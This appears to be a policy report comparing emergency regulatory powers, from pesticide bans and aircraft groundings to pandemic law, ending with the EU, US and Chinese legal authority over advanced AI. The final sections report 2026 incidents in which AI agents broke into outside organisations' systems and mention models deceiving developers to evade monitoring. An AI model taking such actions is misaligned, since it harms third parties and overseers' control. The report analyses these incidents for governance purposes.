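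The Supreme Court's majority did not dispute that COVID-19 was dangerous, but held that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate hazards of work, whereas people could also catch the virus at home, at school or at a sports event. Because the rule covered some 84 million workers, the majority also wanted clearer permission from Congress. OSHA could attempt the rule because the law was broadly worded, but the court did not accept that Congress had intended such a measure. A more specific clause on epidemics would have covered fewer situations, but a rule based on it might have survived.

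### Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the lowest legal threshold for emergency action of the four agencies. Under the federal aviation statute, its head may issue an immediate order without notice when "of the opinion that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce". The order lasts until the agency lifts it, though airlines and manufacturers can seek review in a federal appeals court. The FAA can also ground an aircraft model by emergency airworthiness directive, without the public comment that usually adds months to a safety rule.

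On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described this software in the pilots' manual. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

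In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that the model could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The agency judged the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed to fix it, and relied on pilots to recognise the problem and react quickly.

The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said a review had found no basis for grounding it. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that linked the two flights. The FAA acted three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

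Foreign regulators moved first because they accepted weaker evidence. They acted after two new aircraft of the same model crashed shortly after take-off within five months, while the FAA waited for data showing a common cause. But no major regulator had grounded the model after the first crash. Foreign regulators depended heavily on information from Boeing and the FAA. According to a 2020 investigation by the House of Representatives' transport committee, Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and the FAA had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees.

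The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for twenty months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems of this kind. The FAA has since acted faster. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded most aircraft of that model the next day, although nobody had died. In November 2025 it grounded the MD-11 cargo aircraft four days after a fatal crash in Louisville, Kentucky. Both events were obvious physical failures, which are easier to recognise than faulty software.

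### Why agencies hold back

The table compares the time each agency took with the shortest wait the law required. The starting events provided evidence of varying strength, so the table does not rank the agencies.

| Case | Starting event | Emergency measure in force | Time taken | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPA | Thyroid study, August 2022 | 6 August 2024 | About 2 years | None |
| 7-OH | Health department's recommendation, July 2025 | 9 December 2026 (due) | Over 16 months | 30 days |
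| COVID-19 in health care | WHO's declaration, 30 January 2020 | 21 June 2021 | Almost 17 months | None |
| 737 MAX | First crash, 29 October 2018 | 13 March 2019 | 135 days | None |

In every case, nearly all the delay came before the agency decided to act. Congress made these powers quick by letting orders take effect before a full hearing and, for drugs, by requiring few findings and barring judicial review. These features save time only after officials decide to act. Officials can still be slow to act, or not act at all, when a power is easy to use. The FAA hesitated, and the EPA had earlier left section 157 of the Clean Air Act unused against CFCs.

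Emergency clauses usually require evidence that serious harm will occur within months, a test that suits a defective aircraft much better than a chemical that causes cancer decades later. The EPA could meet the test for the herbicide DCPA because a short exposure at a critical stage of pregnancy might do lifelong damage. For most slow hazards, an agency has to use the ordinary procedure, however strong the evidence.

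Officials also have reason to fear losing in court, because a defeat blocks the order, gives opponents a precedent, and makes the agency look reckless. OSHA's long gap in emergency standards after the 1983 asbestos case fits this explanation, though it also spans several administrations that disliked new regulation. Removing court review, as Congress did for temporary drug bans, takes away much of this fear but also the main check on mistakes. A mistaken ban can stop useful research or make it a crime to possess a harmless substance.

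Some caution is reasonable because grounding an aircraft strands passengers and costs airlines money, and suspending a pesticide can ruin a crop. Companies will complain at once if an official acts too early, but if the official waits, the people the order would have protected may never learn that they were at risk. This gives officials an incentive to wait until a disaster makes the need obvious.

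The hardest problem is that companies often hold the evidence regulators need. The EPA could not assess DCPA properly without AMVAC's study, and the FAA did not know enough about Boeing's software. Companies can also weaken the case for an order by acting voluntarily, as food manufacturers did with diacetyl. The EPA avoided this second problem with DCPA by pointing out that it could not enforce AMVAC's promise.

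A power to demand data may therefore save more time than a power to ban. Pesticide law lets the EPA suspend a product if its maker has not supplied a required study, without having to prove harm. The agency waited about nine years to threaten to suspend the pesticide DCPA, and its maker, AMVAC, delivered the missing thyroid study four months later. The company had already begun the work, so the threat may not be the only reason the study arrived, but the EPA could have made that threat years earlier.

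## National powers unlocked by declaring an emergency

An American official needs only a finding about the product to suspend a pesticide or ground an aircraft. Other powers are unavailable until a president or minister declares an emergency. The declaration usually changes little by itself, but it lets officials choose from a set of powers that lawmakers enacted earlier.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, declaring an emergency activates presidential powers that would otherwise be unavailable (Aftergood, 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress need not approve the declaration or the renewal. Some other countries require the legislature's consent or allow a declaration only for listed events.

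One hazard can call for several declarations. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, and the president declared a national emergency on 13 March. Neither declaration let doctors use an unapproved vaccine. That required a separate finding and a further declaration, which the health secretary made on 4 February and 27 March respectively.

### Emergency authorisation of the first COVID-19 vaccine

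American law normally bars the sale of a vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe, pure and potent. Congress passed the main statute on emergency exceptions in 2004. Once the health secretary has declared that an emergency justifies using unapproved products, the FDA can authorise a particular one if it meets four conditions, listed in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020):

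- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against it.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate approved alternative is available.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied for this authorisation on 20 November 2020 with results from a trial of about 44,000 people. In the main analysis, 8 people given the vaccine caught COVID-19, compared with 162 given a placebo. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, with one abstention, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day.

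The companies completed their application for full approval the following May. The table compares the two applications.

| | Emergency authorisation | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Application received | 20 November 2020 | 18 May 2021 |
| Decision | 11 December 2020 | 23 August 2021 |
| Length of review | 21 days | 97 days |
| Follow-up after the second dose | Median of two months | Up to six months |

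Full approval came 255 days after the emergency authorisation because its application was filed 179 days later and its review took 76 days longer.

Much of the wait before the second application was spent gathering evidence. In October 2020 guidance, the FDA asked for a median of two months' follow-up, partly because harmful reactions to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks. According to Pfizer, the full application added longer-term results and data on manufacturing and facilities. Extending the follow-up from two months to six takes about four months under any law. The emergency route therefore probably saved at least four months, because even a 21-day review of the fuller evidence could not have started until the longer follow-up was complete.

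The 255 days is an upper limit, and probably too high. Americans were already receiving the vaccine, so full approval was less urgent. The length of a review also depends on how many people the agency assigns to it. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Naik, 2021) gives the official deadline for a decision as 16 January 2022. FDA minutes (2021) show that in July the reviewers adopted a new target of 15 September, and they finished more than three weeks before that date. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, said the review had taken about 40% of the usual time, according to RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation.

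The FDA, not the emergency statute, set the two-month standard, and the agency defended it in a public dispute with the White House, as RAPS reports. A lower standard would have allowed an earlier decision on weaker evidence. Regulators in Britain, Canada, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia authorised the vaccine before the FDA did, which added to the pressure on it to finish.

These estimates measure the value of having an emergency route at all. Having it in advance may have added nothing for this vaccine. The health secretary's first finding, cited in the authorisation letter from the FDA (2020), came 290 days before Pfizer applied. If the 2004 statute had not existed, Congress could have passed a similar one while the companies were developing and testing the vaccine, just as it passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in March 2020.

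The existing law mattered more for products that were ready early. The FDA authorised the first American COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, the day of the health secretary's finding. But the emergency rules also slowed testing, because they required hospital and university laboratories to get FDA authorisation for tests developed in-house, which normally needed none. The agency relaxed this requirement on 29 February.

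Early authorisation can also weaken later evidence. Trial participants who had received the placebo could leave the study to get the vaccine, leaving researchers with no unvaccinated group for long-term comparison. The FDA asked companies to explain in advance how they would deal with this.

### Britain's unused emergency act

Britain also passed an emergency law in 2004, the Civil Contingencies Act. Part 2 lets ministers restrict travel, ban gatherings and create offences across the United Kingdom without a prior vote in Parliament. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report of the official COVID-19 inquiry, describes the three conditions ministers must meet, known as the triple lock. An emergency must have happened or be about to happen, existing law must be inadequate, and the need for new rules must be urgent. The rules lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and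 after 30 days unless ministers renew them.

Ministers did not use this power in 2020. COBR, the government's crisis committee, decided against it on 2 March because there was still time to pass a new law. Officials expected infections to peak in about eight weeks, so they doubted that the need met the legal test of urgency and feared that a court might strike down rules made under the power. A briefing for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, also warned that the first use of such extreme powers would "signal lack of grip".

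The urgency condition discouraged early action, because a government that saw the epidemic coming had time to legislate and so found it harder to show that it needed emergency powers.

Ministers relied on two other laws. The first, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, lets them make rules to control an infection and, in urgent cases, bring those rules into force immediately. They used it on 10 February, eleven days after WHO's declaration, to let officials screen and detain arriving travellers.

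The second was the Coronavirus Act. Officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic, which they had started after a 2016 exercise exposed gaps in the law. COBR ordered work on a new bill on 5 February 2020. The government introduced it on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March after three sitting days in Parliament.

The 1984 act saved only a few days. Ministers used it to close pubs and restaurants in England from 21 March, four days before the Coronavirus Act became law. Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March, but England's stay-at-home rules took legal effect only on 26 March. The Coronavirus Act was in force by then, so a lockdown clause in that act would have taken effect just as soon. Ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland lacked some of the 1984 act's powers until the Coronavirus Act provided them on 25 March.

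A lack of legal power also does not explain why England did not lock down earlier, since the 1984 act was available throughout. In February COBR assumed that new legislation would not be needed before the end of March. Hallett concludes that COBR underestimated the chance that ministers would have to act well before the peak.

The British case weakens, but does not refute, the claim that a lack of standing authority greatly delays a response. Parliament could move quickly because the government had a large majority, a draft bill and little organised opposition. The United States, with its slower legislature, might have taken much longer. A bill drafted in advance can provide much of the speed of a standing power without giving ministers that power in the meantime. The draft guidelines on nuclear accidents served a similar purpose after Chernobyl.

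The speed reduced parliamentary scrutiny. By 3 March 2022 the government had presented 582 sets of COVID-19 regulations to Parliament, 118 of them under an urgent procedure that let them take effect before a vote. Hallett questions whether all of these were urgent. The government advised people to wear face coverings on 11 May 2020 but did not require them on public transport until 15 June, which arguably left time for the ordinary procedure.

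A UK parliamentary committee argued that emergency powers are "lent, not granted" and that ministers should return them as quickly as possible. One witness told the Constitution Committee that relying on ordinary laws had raised concerns about legal certainty, excessive breadth and accountability.

Using the 2004 act would have changed who was in charge as well as how often Parliament voted. Johnson later argued for a single response across the United Kingdom. Mark Drakeford and Nicola Sturgeon, who led the Welsh and Scottish governments, preferred public health law because it let them respond to conditions in their own countries. Hallett did not decide which route would have been better.

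### Disaster deaths and misuse across countries

Nine in ten national constitutions now contain emergency provisions, and 99 countries were in a declared state of emergency at the start of May 2020. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt built an index to compare these provisions. Half of it measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who may do so, who must agree, and which events qualify. The other half measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

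Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declare emergencies more often when the rules make it easy. Economic crises also make governments more likely to declare an emergency on grounds of political turmoil. In a later chapter with the same title, they report that at least 137 countries had an emergency between 1985 and 2014, and argue that researchers should analyse natural disasters and political turmoil separately.

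The two economists then tested whether emergency powers save lives. They used up to 1,511 annual observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. They compared deaths with the strength of each constitution's emergency powers, adjusting for the number of people affected, national income, population and form of government.

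Countries with stronger emergency powers had more deaths, although the powers are intended to reduce them. The power to suspend basic rights was the part of the index most closely linked to deaths. The overall difficulty of declaring an emergency made no significant difference to deaths, although easy declarations were associated with more deaths in large earthquakes and floods. In more serious disasters, governments with greater emergency powers also committed more violations of physical rights, such as torture and political imprisonment.

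Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret this as evidence of misuse. Governments may use a disaster to silence critics or expand their own power when they should be organising rescues. For example, after a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and consolidated a dictatorship that lasted for decades. Between 2000 and 2010, the presidents of Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru issued 292 decrees under states of emergency.

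But the results were much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the deaths, the effect should be concentrated in years when the powers were active. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may instead handle disasters badly for other reasons, such as weak courts or a politicised army. The researchers adjusted for several differences between countries and for deaths in the previous year, but could not rule out this explanation.

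The study also measured deaths, not how quickly governments acted. The index covers only constitutional text, as the economists' book *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* makes clear, so it leaves out powers granted by statute, such as those in the American vaccine law and both British acts. The study is therefore better evidence against letting a leader suspend rights than against giving a health agency a limited power over medicines.

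Other studies of misuse disagree. Christian Davenport found in 1996 that governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions were less willing to repress people. Linda Camp Keith and Steven Poe found in 2004 that tighter limits on the executive were associated with more human rights abuses, perhaps because leaders who felt constrained ignored the rules. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democratic decline often begins with a declared emergency. A leader who already intends to weaken democracy may declare an emergency to do so, so the declaration may be a symptom of the decline as well as a cause.

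### Emergencies that last for decades

President Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents kept renewing the emergency, most recently in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). In March 2026, President Trump extended a second emergency over Iran, dating from 1995, for another year, calling Iran an "unusual and extraordinary threat" in a Federal Register notice (2026). At least 30 emergencies were in force in February 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service count that Aftergood reported. By January 2025 the number had risen to around 40, according to Little, who writes about history.

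Renewal is so routine that a lapse is usually an oversight or makes little difference. The 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous year's notice had come two months early. An emergency that protected Russian uranium payments from seizure expired in 2013, but a newer declaration already covered the same property.

Some old emergency declarations still have a use. The FAS, a science policy group, cites a congressional report that the 1979 emergency continues largely because it provides the legal basis for settling who owns the former Shah's disputed assets. Ending it without a replacement law could disrupt those cases. Congress could pass such a law, but it has little reason to do so while annual renewal requires only the president's signature.

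Congress has also lost much of its power to end an emergency. The 1976 act originally let the two houses do so by a resolution that the president could not veto. After the Supreme Court struck down similar provisions in 1983, Congress changed the procedure, and the president can now veto the resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

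### Courts and old statutes

American courts have been more willing to limit what a power covers than to decide whether an emergency exists. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords from evicting many tenants, arguing that people who lost their homes would spread COVID-19. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules to stop disease spreading between states and gives examples such as fumigation and pest control. The law did not require an emergency declaration.

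The Supreme Court ended the eviction ban on 26 August 2021. The majority held that the examples in the law limited it to measures that deal with disease much more directly than an eviction ban does. It also wanted clear permission from Congress for a measure affecting so many people and so much property. The CDC's defenders replied that the 1944 law was broadly worded because nobody can list in advance what an epidemic will require.

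The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president extensive control over foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the act does not authorise any tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026).

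By then the government had collected more than $130 billion under the act, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours the government announced replacement tariffs under section 122 of a 1974 trade law. That section applies to problems with international payments, limits tariffs to 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

Both measures were in force for about a year before the Supreme Court ended them. A government can therefore respond quickly under a broad old statute, even if the courts later reject the response, but tenants, landlords and importers have to plan around rules that may disappear. OSHA's vaccination-or-testing standard, by contrast, was enforceable for only three days.

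### Expiry dates, votes and narrow triggers

An expiry date works best when someone other than the person using the power must approve any extension. American presidents can renew an emergency alone, and they nearly always do. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act was due to expire after two years unless ministers extended it by regulation, and many of its provisions ended on schedule on 25 March 2022. The British case is only one example, and ministers needed the powers less by then.

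Frequent votes give legislators more control, but they can lead a government to use a different law. British officials listed the repeated votes required by the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a drawback of using it. Urgent rules under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 needed approval only within 28 days and had no fixed time limit. The 2004 act's strict safeguards therefore did little to protect scrutiny while the less demanding law was available.

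Hallett recommended applying similar safeguards to public health law. Parliament would normally approve major emergency rules before they took effect. Urgent rules would typically expire within two months, and ministers would report on their use every two months. The UK government replied that expiry dates and reports can be useful, but it left the choice of procedure to whichever government faces the emergency.

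A narrow trigger limits misuse by restricting when officials can use a power. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results suggest that stricter conditions lead to fewer declarations without a detectable rise in disaster deaths. But a condition can also rule out the early action that the power was meant to allow, as the urgency test did in Britain. The British government has promised to review the 2004 act by March 2027, including whether to adjust the triple lock for pandemics. Hallett suggested, as one option, using the act only until Parliament passes a more specific law.

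## Legal authority over advanced AI already in force

If strong evidence emerged that a widely used AI model was dangerous, the European Commission could try to order it off the EU market the next day, and Chinese officials could suspend the service. No American official has a clear power like that over a US-built model, so the US government would probably have to ask a court. The first real test of this law came in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of several outside organisations.

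### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, could do so only from 2 August 2026.

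The mildest power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can do this without first finding a danger. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers.

The next step is to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office do this, after consulting a board of member states, if the information it has is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any access the company's own staff have. The Office can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did.

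*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence for the harshest measure.

These measures are requests backed by fines, which the European Commission's *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion for refusing a recall. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

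The implementing regulation provides the fastest route. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It must show urgency, a risk of serious damage, and a prima facie infringement, meaning the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no waiting period.

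| Power | What the law requires first | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | A stated purpose and legal basis | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Evaluate a model | Consultation of the board, and missing information or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
| Request risk reduction | An evaluation that raised serious concern | None |
| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | A measure that is necessary and appropriate | None |
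| Order interim measures | Urgency, risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None |
| Impose a fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to reply | At least 21 days for the reply |

No court has tested the interim power, and a company could challenge it in at least two ways. The Commission based the regulation on clauses that let it arrange evaluations and set safeguards for fining cases, and neither clause mentions emergency orders. The Act also does not list disobeying such an order as conduct the Commission can fine, though it might count as some other infringement. The trigger could be a problem too, because a model can be dangerous without being unlawful. A provider that assessed a risk carefully but got it wrong might have broken no rule.

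### Changing which models the Act covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Commission can change this figure by delegated act, a rule that alters details of an EU law under a power granted by that law. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, the change takes effect if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and it ends early if both say they will not object.

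This resembles the opt-out procedures in treaties, except that an objection from either institution stops the change for everyone. The process takes months, but the European Commission does not need it to act on one worrying model. The Commission says it can designate a model individually on grounds such as its tested capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that the Act's procedures for changing its rules do not specify what information should prompt a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But it means no finding obliges the Commission to begin changing the rules, which was also true of the parties to the Montreal Protocol.

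The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later, but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to the articles on information, evaluations, measures or fines. The Omnibus allowed delegated acts on two more subjects and kept the existing procedure for the computing threshold.

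### Models still in testing

Many of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers such cases. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, so using its powers on an unreleased model raises hard questions of interpretation.

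Both can be right, because the duties and the remedies differ in scope. The Commission could ask for information about an unreleased model and perhaps fine its provider for assessing its risks badly. An interim order might prevent its release. But a recall has no effect on a model that has no customers, and none of the listed measures plainly lets the Commission stop a company from running a model on its own computers.

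Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, described a further problem to Soares. A provider can respond to a restriction by announcing that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit suggested that regulators state in advance what they might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its maker has fixed the fault.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office lacks political backing, money and expertise. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

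### American reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

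How these laws define an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. In California, an incident generally counts only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have no duty to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody.

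*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act, which found that developers have no duty to report near misses and that nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. Aviation accident investigators rely heavily on such minor events.

None of the three state laws gives officials the power to order a stop, comparable to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. The laws require publication and reporting, and set penalties for violations. SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the attorney general must seek it in court. An official who received an alarming report would need some other law to act on it.

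### Federal emergency statutes

Several existing US laws give the president some authority over advanced AI. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block dealings with a foreign developer, but it is of little use against an American company selling to American customers. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat a ban in court in 2020. Export controls can stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad but do not restrict the model's use at home.

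The Defense Production Act lets the president give government orders priority and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Kolt and colleagues note. The power to collect information could help officials assess a threat, but it does not let them switch a model off.

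Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a power to shut down advanced AI. It lets the president close or take over facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. The government could argue that this covers data centres, but Congress wrote the section for telephones and telegraphs. After the Supreme Court's rulings on evictions and tariffs, few lawyers would be confident of winning that argument.

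Federal officials could still ask a company to withdraw a model, and a company facing strong evidence might well agree. They could also seek an injunction under consumer protection law if the company's safety claims were false. Neither option gives them standing authority over dangerous models. The EPA and the FAA can act at once because companies need their approval to sell a pesticide or an airliner, but AI developers need no such federal licence.

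### China

In February 2025 the Chinese government listed AI safety incidents in its national emergency plan, alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan assigns responsibility for preparing for and responding to these hazards, but the power to compel a company comes from other laws. The listing therefore mainly settles in advance that the emergency system handles serious AI incidents.

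Regulators have a more direct power under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which Kolt and colleagues class as binding on service providers. They can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Many services offered to the public must also pass a security assessment and register before launch, which lets regulators delay a release.

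Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give network operators as little as one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident if they run critical infrastructure, and four hours in most other cases. These deadlines are much shorter than any American state's, and the duty to report depends on the damage to a network, whatever caused it. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

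The Chinese rules have a gap similar to the European one. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that a company keeps in-house. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model broke into another firm's systems, cybersecurity law would apply, but regulators could not use their power to suspend a public service because the model would not be part of one.

### The Council of Europe's convention

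The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed that year. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. A year after it opened, no state had ratified it.

The convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to manage its risks. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban, but it can satisfy that duty by considering a ban and deciding against one. The treaty exempts national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with rights.

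Despite its name, the convention lacks the features that let parties to some framework treaties tighten the rules quickly. Its conference of the parties may discuss additions, but it has no special procedure for adopting protocols, so governments would have to negotiate and ratify any protocol in the usual way. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Basel Convention's export ban needed acceptance from only three-quarters of the parties, and that requirement still held it up for 24 years.

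The treaty is also limited by its membership. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income members of the OECD. China, where developers build many of the strongest models, was not among them.

National law in other countries does little to fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that regulate AI without hosting a frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions they found were binding. Outside the EU, none required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every government evaluation body they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

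### Who learned what in 2026

In the first known case of the year, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, in May. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026), the site stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May, and its operators deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI did not confirm its agents' involvement until September, when it said they had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

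| Incident | When it happened | When officials or the public learned of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May | September |
| OpenAI agent and an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government learned in September |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | Public on 21 July, the Commission shortly before |
| Anthropic models and three companies | During cybersecurity tests | Public on 30 July, the Commission shortly before |
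| A Google model and three companies | During a cybersecurity test | Public on 18 September |

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on the July cases before disclosing them publicly, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act may have encouraged this, since by then the companies had spent a year in regular talks with the AI Office about their duties and knew that enforcement would start within days.

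A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems case under the same law (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Euractiv adds that it leaves unclear how serious an incident must be. Most large developers have also signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

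Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that similar incidents in future might not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

Shorter deadlines would not necessarily have helped. Euractiv described the RubyGems case in September as recently discovered, and a 72-hour limit has no effect during the months before a company notices what its agents have done. Similarly, an earlier warning about the Medicare breach was possible only if OpenAI knew about it earlier. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it may not know that anyone has broken in. For this kind of hazard, a duty to keep and review records of what agents do might save more time than a tighter deadline.

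### How officials responded

The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, when the AI Office sent information requests to providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The mailing was so broad that the AI Office was probably preparing it before July, and the break-ins may have had little to do with it.

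On 11 September a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). In November it was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter summarised in the same newsletter urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

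Four months after the announcement, the Commission was still collecting information. It had lacked enforcement powers for only the first twelve days, so missing authority explains less than a tenth of that time. Part of the remaining delay was deliberate, since the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fail. The doubts about unreleased models and the small size of its evaluation unit gave it further reasons for caution. OpenAI had also begun strengthening its safeguards, which made an emergency order harder to justify, as voluntary steps by food companies once did for OSHA.

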